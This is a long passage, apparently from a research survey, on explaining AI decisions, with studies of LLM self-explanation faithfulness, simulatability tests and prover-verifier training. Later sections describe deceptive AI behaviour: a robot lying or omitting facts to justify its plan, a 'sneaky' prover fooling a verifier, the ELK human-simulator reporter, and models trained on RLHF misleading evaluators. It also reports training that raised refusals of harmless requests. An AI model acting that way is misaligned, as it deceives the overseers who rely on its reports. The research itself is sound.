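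Several people said the adaptive robot made them stressed. One said its questions made him forget what it had just told him. Monitoring the listener's understanding takes some of their attention, which is a drawback if the subject is already difficult.

In other experiments, adaptation changed people's behaviour more than their learning. *Let people fail!* (2024) reports that people given adaptive explanations by a computer did more during training and moved faster in the later test, but otherwise behaved much like those given conventional ones. *Consistent guidance, happier learners*, Science of Intelligence's account of an experiment with the robot tutor Pepper, reports that predictability may matter more than adapting to each person.

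### Anticipating the most common mistake

An explainer may not need to track individuals if it can predict what most people will get wrong. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this idea on 628 people who had to recommend exercises (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 2024). One model made a recommendation, and another predicted what an average person would choose. The explanation covered only the differences between the two choices. For instance, if most people would recommend running to someone with sore knees, the explanation might cover why swimming would be better, without listing all the benefits of swimming.

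These explanations improved people's ability to make good decisions on their own more than explanations that simply justified the AI's recommendation. The experiment also included two useful comparisons:

- Some people received explanations that compared the recommendation with a random alternative. They learned less than people whose explanations used the predicted choice, but the difference was only marginally significant.
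- Others made their own choice first, and the explanation compared the recommendation with that choice. They learned about as much as people whose explanations used the predicted choice, but felt less competent and less in control.

The random alternative works much like a stranger's user model. The result suggests, but doesn't firmly establish, that a good prediction of people's beliefs may help. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that personalised predictions might help more. There is reason to doubt this, because the participants who made their own choice first learned no more, even though the explainer knew exactly what each of them had chosen. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they also saw the explanation later, and knowing what someone chose doesn't reveal why they chose it.

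### When a user model is worth the cost

Tracking each person's understanding is most valuable when people misunderstand different things. Suppose 100 refused applicants read the bank's chart: 60 wrongly believe that closing all their loans would be best, 10 wrongly believe that their income counted against them, and 30 make no mistake. One printed sentence about closing loans could help the 60. A user model could help at most 10 more, and might annoy some of the 30 by correcting beliefs they don't hold. But if the 70 mistaken applicants had a dozen different false beliefs among them, no short warning could cover them all, and tracking would be much more useful.

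The explainer also needs good evidence of what someone believes. A question about an ICE curve can reveal a particular misreading, whereas a pause in typing could mean confusion, careful thought or an interruption. Even a correct inference is useful only if it improves what the explainer says next. This may be why the Navigator's corrections worked much better when it also answered the question.

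It would make sense for a bank to first find out which mistakes applicants commonly make and correct them in the standard explanation. The chatbot could then answer questions and point out any misunderstandings they reveal. Tracking each applicant's beliefs throughout a long conversation is harder to justify for a single loan decision, because none of these experiments showed that tracking taught people more than answering their questions well. It may be worthwhile for someone who will supervise a complex system for years, since an unnoticed false belief could affect thousands of decisions.

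## Are the beliefs people form from explanations true of the system?

A user gives the language model Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asks for a short story about two of them. The model always picks *Phineas and Ferb*, which is first on the list, and its written reasoning mentions that the show "was a big hit". A reader would naturally conclude that the model prefers famous shows. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the order of the list. The model picked the show in 30 of 30 responses when it was at the top but only 4 of 30 when it was at the bottom, so position mattered more than fame.

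The reader in this case has understood the explanation correctly, but the resulting belief about the model is still false. An explainer that tracked the reader's understanding would find nothing to correct, because the reader's belief matches the explanation.

### Why a model's account of itself can be wrong

A language model writes an explanation of its answer the way it writes anything else, by producing likely text one piece at a time. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the computation behind the answer. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training. Developers reward models for good responses to individual prompts, but don't usually compare a model's description of its behaviour in one conversation with its actual behaviour in another. A model can therefore learn to describe how it handles loan applications in a way that sounds sensible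 but doesn't help predict its decisions.

Explanations that a model writes after its answer, known as post-hoc explanations, are the most prone to this problem. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer (a chain of thought) can influence the answer, because the model's earlier text becomes part of its input. But the reasoning can still leave out what mattered most, as it did with the television shows.

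Explanations can mislead users without any deliberate deception. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear), invented facts and bias among the reasons a coherent explanation may be misleading. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) had already warned that people find such explanations convincing although it is unclear whether they are accurate. According to *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), accuracy varies so much between models and tasks that good results on one task are no reason to trust a model's explanations on another.

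### Turning an explanation into predictions

Researchers don't know the model's true reasons, but they can check what an explanation implies about other cases. This check is called counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed two measures of it for language models. Generality is how widely an explanation applies beyond the original case, and precision is how often the predictions people draw from it are right. "We refuse everyone with late payments" is very general, but imprecise if the bank approves many such people. "We refused you because you have exactly five open loans and three late payments" may be precise, but it applies to hardly any other applicants.

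As in forward simulation, researchers measure the gain over a baseline, so observers make predictions before and after they see the explanation. This design goes back to *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Hase and Bansal also balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so that people couldn't succeed only by working out the correct answer. They had people predict every case, including those the explanation didn't seem to cover.

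In one study, students made over 2,100 predictions of the outputs of models that classified film reviews or people's incomes, with help from one of five types of explanation. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised it on altered inputs by about 10 points. None of the other 18 comparisons was statistically significant, and with 20 comparisons we would expect about one significant result by chance even if no explanation worked. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

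To see how such a test works, suppose that a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. It refuses an applicant and gives late payments as the reason. An observer then predicts its decisions on 20 similar applications. Without the explanation, the observer assumes that similar applicants will get the same answer and predicts 20 refusals. With it, the observer predicts a refusal for everyone with late payments and an approval for everyone else:

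| Number of applications | Late payments? | Model's decision | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Yes | Refuse | Right | Right |
| 1 | Yes | Approve | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | No | Approve | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | No | Refuse | Right | Wrong |

The observer gets 14 out of 20 right (70%) without the explanation and 17 (85%) with it. The explanation corrects five mistakes but causes two new ones, for a net gain of 15 percentage points. Late payments do affect this model's output, but other factors do too.

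### A positive case

A gain of 15 points is more impressive for an observer who starts at 70% than for one who starts at 40%, because there is less room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In the loan example, the score is (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, so the explanation achieved half of the possible improvement. A score of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanation, and a negative score means the explanation made predictions less accurate.

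They applied this measure to 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions about records such as a patient's symptoms or an employee's job, and responded to moral dilemmas. For each question, five other language models tried to predict the model's answer to a similar one. Most of the similar questions came from real records that differed in one or two features, so the researchers didn't have to invent unrealistic cases.

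The explanations raised the observers' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Explanations from the model that made the decision also helped more than explanations from another model that gave the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model has access to some information about its own decisions that other models lack.

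But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that it avoids active measures on principle when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Someone who read only the first answer would have formed a clear but false idea of how the model generally makes such choices.

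Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the researchers recorded only one response to each question. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness. If a model gives its usual answer nine times out of ten, even a perfect explanation can't raise an observer's accuracy above 90% on average. Chance is a less likely reason for the swerving car, since Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same in that dilemma.

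### When people make the predictions

The observers in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) also tested 28 people, most of whom used language models frequently. The participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it.

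| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

People became much more confident but hardly more accurate. They made 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, so the paper overstates the result by calling it a consistent benefit.

One question was whether the pins in a bowling alley could be replaced with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. GPT-4 answered no, with the explanation that Oscars have a different shape and weight, that they are awards for acting and not targets, and that the game would damage them. The follow-up was whether the answer would change if the Oscars met the specifications for bowling pins. The explanation gives several good reasons for the first answer but doesn't indicate which was decisive, so it is little help with the follow-up. Participants did best when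 the follow-up depended on a criterion that the explanation had clearly stated.

Two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, took a similar test as judges, and their average accuracy seemed to rise far more, by about 31 and 15 points. Most of this is an effect of the scoring. Unlike the people, the judges could reply that they couldn't guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results for one set of follow-up questions, with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation, show what happened:

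| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the judge made a prediction | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Correct when it made one | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Correct overall | 47.6% | 80.7% |

If the explanations had made the judge more willing to guess but no better at guessing, its overall accuracy would still have reached 77%. So nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from its greater willingness to guess. Explanations seem to have made both people and judges more confident, but this raised only the judges' scores.

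This objection doesn't apply to Mayne and colleagues, whose observers had to predict every case. But their result may not hold for people, because in the January study the language-model judges agreed with the human participants only about 60% of the time on questions both had answered.

### Learning about the model or about the task

An observer can also make better predictions without learning anything about the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a June paper by the same two researchers, compared several kinds of explanation for three small open models that answered questions about a passage of text. Some were the models' own words. Others were feature attributions, which the researchers obtained by altering parts of the passage to see which had the most influence on the answer, and then put into sentences. GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to another question about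 the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions:

| Explanation | Average gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 13.8 |
| The model's post-hoc explanation | 3.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten to read fluently | 2.1 |
| The most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 |

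Quoting one sentence from the passage was about four times as useful as the explanation the model wrote after answering. Making the attributions more fluent didn't make them useful.

Step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of the information in it was about the passage rather than the model. In one case, GPT-5-mini read in the reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader of the passage could have noticed. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer when asked when the Eastern office was founded.

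The researchers tested this by giving GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another's answers. Reasoning from the Llama model improved predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 when the reasoning was their own. Only the small difference of 2.1 points can reflect anything specific to the model being predicted. Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations from other models, and their results support the same conclusion. Models' explanations do contain some information specific to the model that produced them, but a gain in prediction can't show how much unless the study also tests explanations from other models.

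### Explaining unusual behaviour

People often want an explanation because a system has done something strange. In their August study, Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline that looks for such behaviour in real conversations and investigates it. One language model flags an unexpected response, then runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

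An investigator asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, its explanation gave the range of returned values for the inputs 10 and 2 as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names "max" and "min" had caused most of the errors.

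The researchers asked two other models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own unusual behaviour. Five observer models then predicted whether particular edits would change it. The observers predicted no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. The researchers next trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from the pipeline's investigations. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

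The same explanations could improve one observer's predictions and worsen another's. Suppose they point to the right prediction 70% of the time. An observer who would otherwise be right 60% of the time gains by following them, while one who would be right 80% of the time loses. A detailed explanation may therefore lead an expert to abandon their own better judgement.

This need not conflict with the positive case, because the tasks were very different. A decision about a patient depends on a short list of features, and the explanation only has to show how those features affect it. A strange mistake in a long conversation could have dozens of causes, including some that nobody would think to mention. The evidence for trusting a model's explanations is therefore weakest for mistakes of this kind, which are also the ones people most need explained.

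Training worked better when the model only had to say whether a given edit would change its behaviour. The improvement carried over to kinds of conversation that weren't in the training data, and the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that was given the same conversations. But the trained models don't seem to be relying on self-knowledge, because a different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well as Qwen3-8B did.

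Claude Opus 4.8 also made no better predictions when it could consult any of three tools that read a model's internal state, including the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they stated the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed.

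### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

Pres and colleagues' Self-CTRL method (June 2026) directly trains a model's explanations and behaviour to agree. The model states its rule for a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and separately responds to a request from that category. A panel of language-model judges scores how well the response fits the rule, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring combinations of rule and response more likely.

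There are two ways to bring a statement and a behaviour into line. Suppose the bank's language model says that it ignores age, but refuses most applicants over 70. Training the explanation would lead it to admit that age counts. Training the behaviour would lead it to stop counting age. Self-CTRL can do either or both, depending on a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

total loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

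The training process reduces this loss, which is lower when rule and response agree. Setting λ to 0 updates only the explanations, and setting it to 1 updates only the behaviour. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as the observer:

| | Before training | Explanation (λ = 0) | Both (λ = 0.5) | Behaviour (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible improvement in the observer's predictions | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
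| Model refused when its rule implied that it would | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 15% | Below 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Training the explanations made the model far more predictable, while training the behaviour made it safer. After the behaviour training, observers still predicted the model's refusals less accurately with its rules than without them, because the rules remained vague. That training also made the model more cautious in general. Its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that they didn't increase substantially.

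Another experiment tested the method on a task with a known right answer. The researchers trained a model to imitate flips of 100 biased coins, then trained it to state biases for 40 of the coins that agreed with its own flips. On ten coins kept out of this training, the match between the model's stated biases and the biases in its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Another model, which had learned the true biases of the other 90 coins, scored 0.62. Its statements matched the coins' true biases slightly better than the first model's did (0.69, compared with 0.63).

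Training can make a model's explanations and behaviour agree by changing either one, so a high score after training doesn't mean that the earlier explanations were right. The model's behaviour may have changed to fit them. An applicant whom the bank refused last month needs an explanation of the model that made the decision, and the retrained model may behave differently. Even training aimed only at the explanations affected behaviour, slightly reducing the success of harmful requests.

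The bank may want the behaviour to change, since a model that ignores age is better than one that admits to discrimination. But its auditors need to know whether training changed the model's decisions or its explanations, so they should test both before and after. Developers who want to improve only the explanations can try to keep the behaviour the same. Karvonen and colleagues did this in a preliminary experiment by penalising changes in the model's ordinary responses. The model behaved almost the same as before, and learned to predict its own behaviour about as well as it did without the penalty.

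Rewarding agreement between a model's rules and its behaviour can also make either one worse. An empty rule is the easiest to follow, and models often settled on "be safe" for every situation until the researchers redesigned the training. One change was to use judges with conflicting ethical outlooks, who would tend to disagree about what a vague rule required. A model might also give up effective ways of working because they are hard to put into words, though Pres and colleagues found little loss of general ability in their tests. The training improves agreement only on the behaviour it samples, so a rule that looks reliable could still fail on rare or hostile requests.

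### How correct does an explanation have to be?

These studies tested explanations whose accuracy nobody knew in advance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment that controlled the accuracy. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Two hundred people looked at wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. A peak in one short stretch of the line meant A and a valley meant B, but other parts of the line had similar peaks and valleys. A heatmap showed participants which stretch mattered.

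For some people, the heatmap covered the right stretch exactly. For others, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew the true rule, and participants couldn't fall back on common sense. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they predicted 20 more without any, then described the pattern they thought the AI was using:

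| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

An explanation that was 70% correct was almost useless. Reducing correctness further had little effect, since people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, as people given the 85% correct explanations could have done anywhere from 15 points worse to 2 points better. Many researchers choose between methods based on small differences in faithfulness scores, and this experiment doesn't show whether such differences matter to users. It also had no group without a heatmap, so it doesn't show whether misplaced heatmaps distracted people or just failed to help.

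People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their performance. Of those shown the fully correct heatmap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 37% of those shown the least correct one, although that group performed barely better than chance.

Even when the heatmaps were perfect, more than half of the people who saw them got fewer than 16 of the 20 test cases right. The heatmaps showed them where to look, but they still had to work out what to look for, and some described only the coloured area without mentioning the line beneath it. A loan applicant with an accurate SHAP chart is in a similar position. A conversation could help, provided that what it adds is also true.

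### Is successful prediction enough?

The same experiment shows that people can predict a system well and still be wrong about it. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 cases right. Of these, 12 described the right rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported none. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, since the shapes were unfamiliar and the descriptions were short. Others may have learned to connect certain shapes with certain answers without realising what the shapes had in common. Of the 14 people who described the rule correctly, 12 also got at least 16 cases right.

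Successful prediction is good evidence of understanding, but people can also predict correctly from a false belief. Like the applicant who stopped checking at two loans, someone who thinks that Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* for its fame will see nothing to contradict that belief as long as the show stays at the top of the list. Ten cases where rival explanations lead to different predictions can therefore reveal more about a person's understanding than a thousand where the predictions are the same.

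Test cases drawn from everyday data, like those Mayne and colleagues used, are realistic, but features that usually occur together will seldom appear separately in them. Edits designed to separate two possible causes, like those in the pipeline Karvonen and colleagues built, are better at catching false beliefs, although someone first has to think of the alternative cause.

How much a false belief matters depends on what the person intends to do. An applicant needs only correct predictions about the effects of changes they might make, but an engineer who has to repair the model needs to know the actual cause. An engineer who believed that fame was the problem might retrain the model to choose obscure shows, and the model could still favour whichever show came first.

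## What alignment research can use, and what happens when the explainer is not cooperative

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often relies on people to judge what a system does. A false belief about a model may lead an engineer to repair the wrong fault, or lead someone overseeing a more powerful system to approve something dangerous. Good explanations from an honest explainer could improve these judgements, but a dishonest explainer could use the same techniques to make them worse.

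### Testing the overseer

Suppose two people review an AI agent's proposed actions, and each approves 95 out of 100. These figures don't show whether either understands the agent. A forward simulation test might show that one can predict what the agent will do in a new situation, while the other approves anything that sounds reasonable. The test should include plenty of cases in which the agent does something wrong, since an overseer has to catch those.

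Researchers who study a model's internals are also users of explanations, and a diagram of a network's features can be leaky in the same way as a SHAP chart. Kim and colleagues expect that it will remain as important as ever to overcome human biases and test explanations quantitatively. For example, a researcher who sees the same feature active in ten refusals may conclude that it causes them. A colleague could test this belief by choosing new prompts and asking the researcher to predict how the model will respond to each, with the feature suppressed for half of them. This test would check whether the researcher has understood the feature's description, while EleutherAI's method checks whether the description is accurate.

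### Explaining in order to learn what people want

Overseers also give feedback, which a system can learn from. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a person who chooses actions partly to teach a robot, and a robot that interprets those actions as lessons. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents a system in which the robots also explain themselves, and reports a test of it with 135 people.

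Each participant commanded three robot scouts looking for a safe path across an unfamiliar map. The scouts could also save time, explore, investigate suspicious devices or collect gold. The researchers gave each participant percentages showing how much each of these four goals mattered, but the scouts had to infer the percentages. In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

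In interpreting the response, the scouts assumed that accepted routes were more likely than rejected ones to fit the participant's priorities, and that the participant was trying to teach the scouts. Three proposals allowed eight possible responses, so the scouts considered which priorities would make this response a better lesson than the other seven.

One group of 45 people saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a brief reason for each, such as that it was among the best for saving time. The third group saw the costs as well, such as less exploration, and how the scouts' estimates of the priorities were changing. Yuan and colleagues measured how well the scouts' ranking of the goals matched the participant's, on a scale from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order):

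| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the scouts' estimates and the participant's priorities | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Participants got better at judging the scouts' estimates during the game | No | Yes | Yes |

If no two goals are equally important, a score of 0.2 means the scouts ranked 60% of the pairs of goals correctly, and 0.5 means 75%. The scouts used the same learning method in every group, so the improvement came from the participants' responses. A commander who knows that a scout is detouring for gold can reject the route because gold doesn't matter, and the scout learns something useful from the rejection.

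People who received full explanations understood the scouts' estimates best, but the scouts did not learn significantly more from these people than from those who received brief explanations. People may have had little opportunity to use the extra knowledge because there were only eight possible responses.

Explanations made no significant difference to trust. Yuan and colleagues suggest this was because the scouts always reached their destination. Bhat (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that people did trust a robot more when it learned their values during a task, if it had started with a poor idea of those values.

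The experiment is good evidence that explanations can help people correct a cooperative system. It doesn't show how much a user model adds, because the system adjusted its explanations to people's reported satisfaction in every group that received them. The participants also had exact percentages to work from, whereas most people couldn't say precisely how much they value speed over safety. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, concludes that researchers still don't understand well how continuing interaction affects alignment.

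### Answers that a weaker system can check

Feedback is less useful when people can't tell whether an answer is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training can cause this problem. They rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school maths problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

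Their remedy trains two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. The prover sometimes has a helpful role and sometimes a "sneaky" one, in which it tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier will accept. The researchers want a prover and verifier with two properties:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
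- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

Real models can only approximate these. In each round, the researchers train a verifier on solutions from earlier provers, then train the prover against that verifier. The prover's reward depends on whether the verifier's score for a solution is above or below the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. For example:

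| Role | Solution | Reward if the score is 0.5 above average | Reward if the score is below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | 0.5 | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | −0.5 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | 0.5 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Correct | −0.5 | −1 |

People could often check solutions that a small model could check. By the end of training, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as those the model had written before this training, and far more of the solutions were correct. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler and people caught fewer of them, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

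The success of training depended on the gap in ability between prover and verifier. Training went well when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool. Nobody knows where a person checking a superhuman system would fall on this scale.

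The method also made the helpful prover less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the two accuracies as 60% and 80%. They propose training one model to solve problems and another, the translator, to rewrite the solutions in a form that a verifier can check. In a test with small, older models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they acknowledge that the original method might have done better if its prover had been able to reason before writing its proof.

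Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, so a faithful translation may be unrelated to how the solver reached that answer. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish checking whether a solution is correct from understanding how the model reasoned. Checking the solution may be enough for a maths problem. But the refused loan applicant wants to know how the model reached its decision, and there is no list of correct answers to use in training explanations of that.

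More recent research extends the approach to harder reasoning. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains verifiers for mathematical proofs in ordinary language. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains language models to turn a problem into explicit assumptions and claims, which a conventional logic program then checks. Fluent writing doesn't affect the program's result, but the program checks only whether the claim follows from the assumptions. If the model misinterprets the problem, it may produce a valid proof of something else. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) adds that verifiers also make mistakes. Rule-based ones can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, and superficial features can sway language models that act as judges.

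### How a user model can help a deceiver

An explainer that knows what someone believes can correct a false belief or exploit it. Model reconciliation makes this precise. A complete explanation must make the robot's plan optimal in the person's model, but only a separate rule requires each edit to that model to agree with the robot's own. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a planner without this rule could deceive people.

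Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, give an example from a search-and-rescue mission. A robot takes a winding route through a damaged building. Its teammate has an old map and wonders why it didn't go through the door on the left. The door is open, but rubble blocks the routes beyond it. Suppose there are three such routes, which would have cost 5, 6 and 7, and the robot's route costs 9. These costs are invented, but they show why a lie can be the shortest explanation:

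| What the robot tells its teammate | True? | Lowest cost on the teammate's map | Does the robot's route look optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 5 | No |
| Rubble blocks the shortest route | Yes | 6 | No |
| Rubble blocks the two shortest routes | Yes | 7 | No |
| Rubble blocks all three routes | Yes | 9 | Yes |
| The door on the left is blocked | No | 9 | Yes |

Without the truth rule, a program that searches for the shortest explanation would choose the lie, even if it had no hostile goal. The lie could do harm even though the robot did take the best route, because a teammate who later needs to escape through that door will believe it is shut.

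A false explanation can be easier for the software to find than a true one, although Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that true explanations may be easier because there are many more false edits to search through. Suppose the two models differ in ten ways, and the software could make 100 different edits if false ones were allowed. Finding a true explanation with three edits could take 175 checks: 10 single edits, 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. Finding a false explanation with one edit would take at most 100.

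A robot that follows the truth rule can still mislead its teammate by leaving things out. Suppose the earthquake has also opened a gap in a wall, creating a route that costs only 4, and the teammate doesn't know about it. A robot that preferred the route costing 9 for some other reason could report all three piles of rubble but not the gap. Every statement would be true, but the teammate would wrongly conclude that the route costing 9 was optimal. The original method avoids this by assuming that the robot is explaining its best plan. If the explainer has goals of its own, only a full list of the differences would be enough.

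Chakraborti and Kambhampati also asked 147 people, in three groups, what they thought of such behaviour. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and the third imagined misleading a robot. People tended to accept the lie about the door, but approval fell when they learned that the teammate would find out, unless the teammate was a robot. They were even more accepting of a true statement that the planner had not used in its reasoning, for example that the two halves of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected.

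These answers are a poor guide to what people would accept from a real system. Respondents were told that the lie would help the team, and they didn't have to imagine being the person deceived. But an overseer usually needs an explanation because they don't yet know whether the system is helping.

Developers can't avoid the danger simply by not building user models. The dashboard study by Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot had developed a model of its users though nobody had designed it to.

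### Answering as the human expects

A system could also learn to give misleading answers because its training can't distinguish them from honest ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this could happen, using a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault.

The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted result looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might leave the camera showing a diamond that is no longer there. To predict this picture correctly, the system must in some sense represent what has happened to the diamond, and the owner would like to ask the system what that was.

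The developers therefore train an extra part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and must hope that it will also answer honestly in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?":

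| Case | Camera shows the diamond? | Diamond in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| Training: obvious tampering with the camera | Yes | No | No | No |
| Later: tampering that people can't detect | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so training gives no reason to prefer the honest one. Human mistakes can even make training favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get one wrong, the simulator will match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 999.

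The human simulator has an excellent user model, but its answers are misleading because they rely only on that model. People would find the answers clear, sensible and consistent with everything they could see. Their resulting mental model would be coherent in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, as long as no further observation revealed the missing diamond.

Rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state would not ensure that they report what that state represents, even though the human simulator needs only the video and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. This reporter could score well because its answers would vary with the internal state.

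The Alignment Research Center, in *ARC's first technical report*, describes the main difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Model reconciliation avoids this difficulty by assuming that both models use the same vocabulary. If the predictor represented the diamond as millions of positions in space, someone would first have to work out which positions corresponded to "the diamond is in the room".

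The thought experiment shows that good answers to easy questions are weak evidence of honest answers to hard ones. It doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training.

### What training on approval can teach

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce responses that score well on a measure of human approval. The measure was imperfect, and in the experiments the models learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the models were wrong.

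For comparison, the researchers rewarded other models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but people's approval of them rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, their explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Kirchner and colleagues' model trained only for correctness had a similar problem. Rewarding approval can make wrong answers convincing, but right answers can be hard to recognise when correctness is the only thing rewarded.

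*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models come to care more about their grader, the automated process that scores them in training, than about the people they are supposed to serve. This is hard to detect because a grader usually rewards what developers want, so models that care more about the grader behave like those that don't. The study distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader and the developers.

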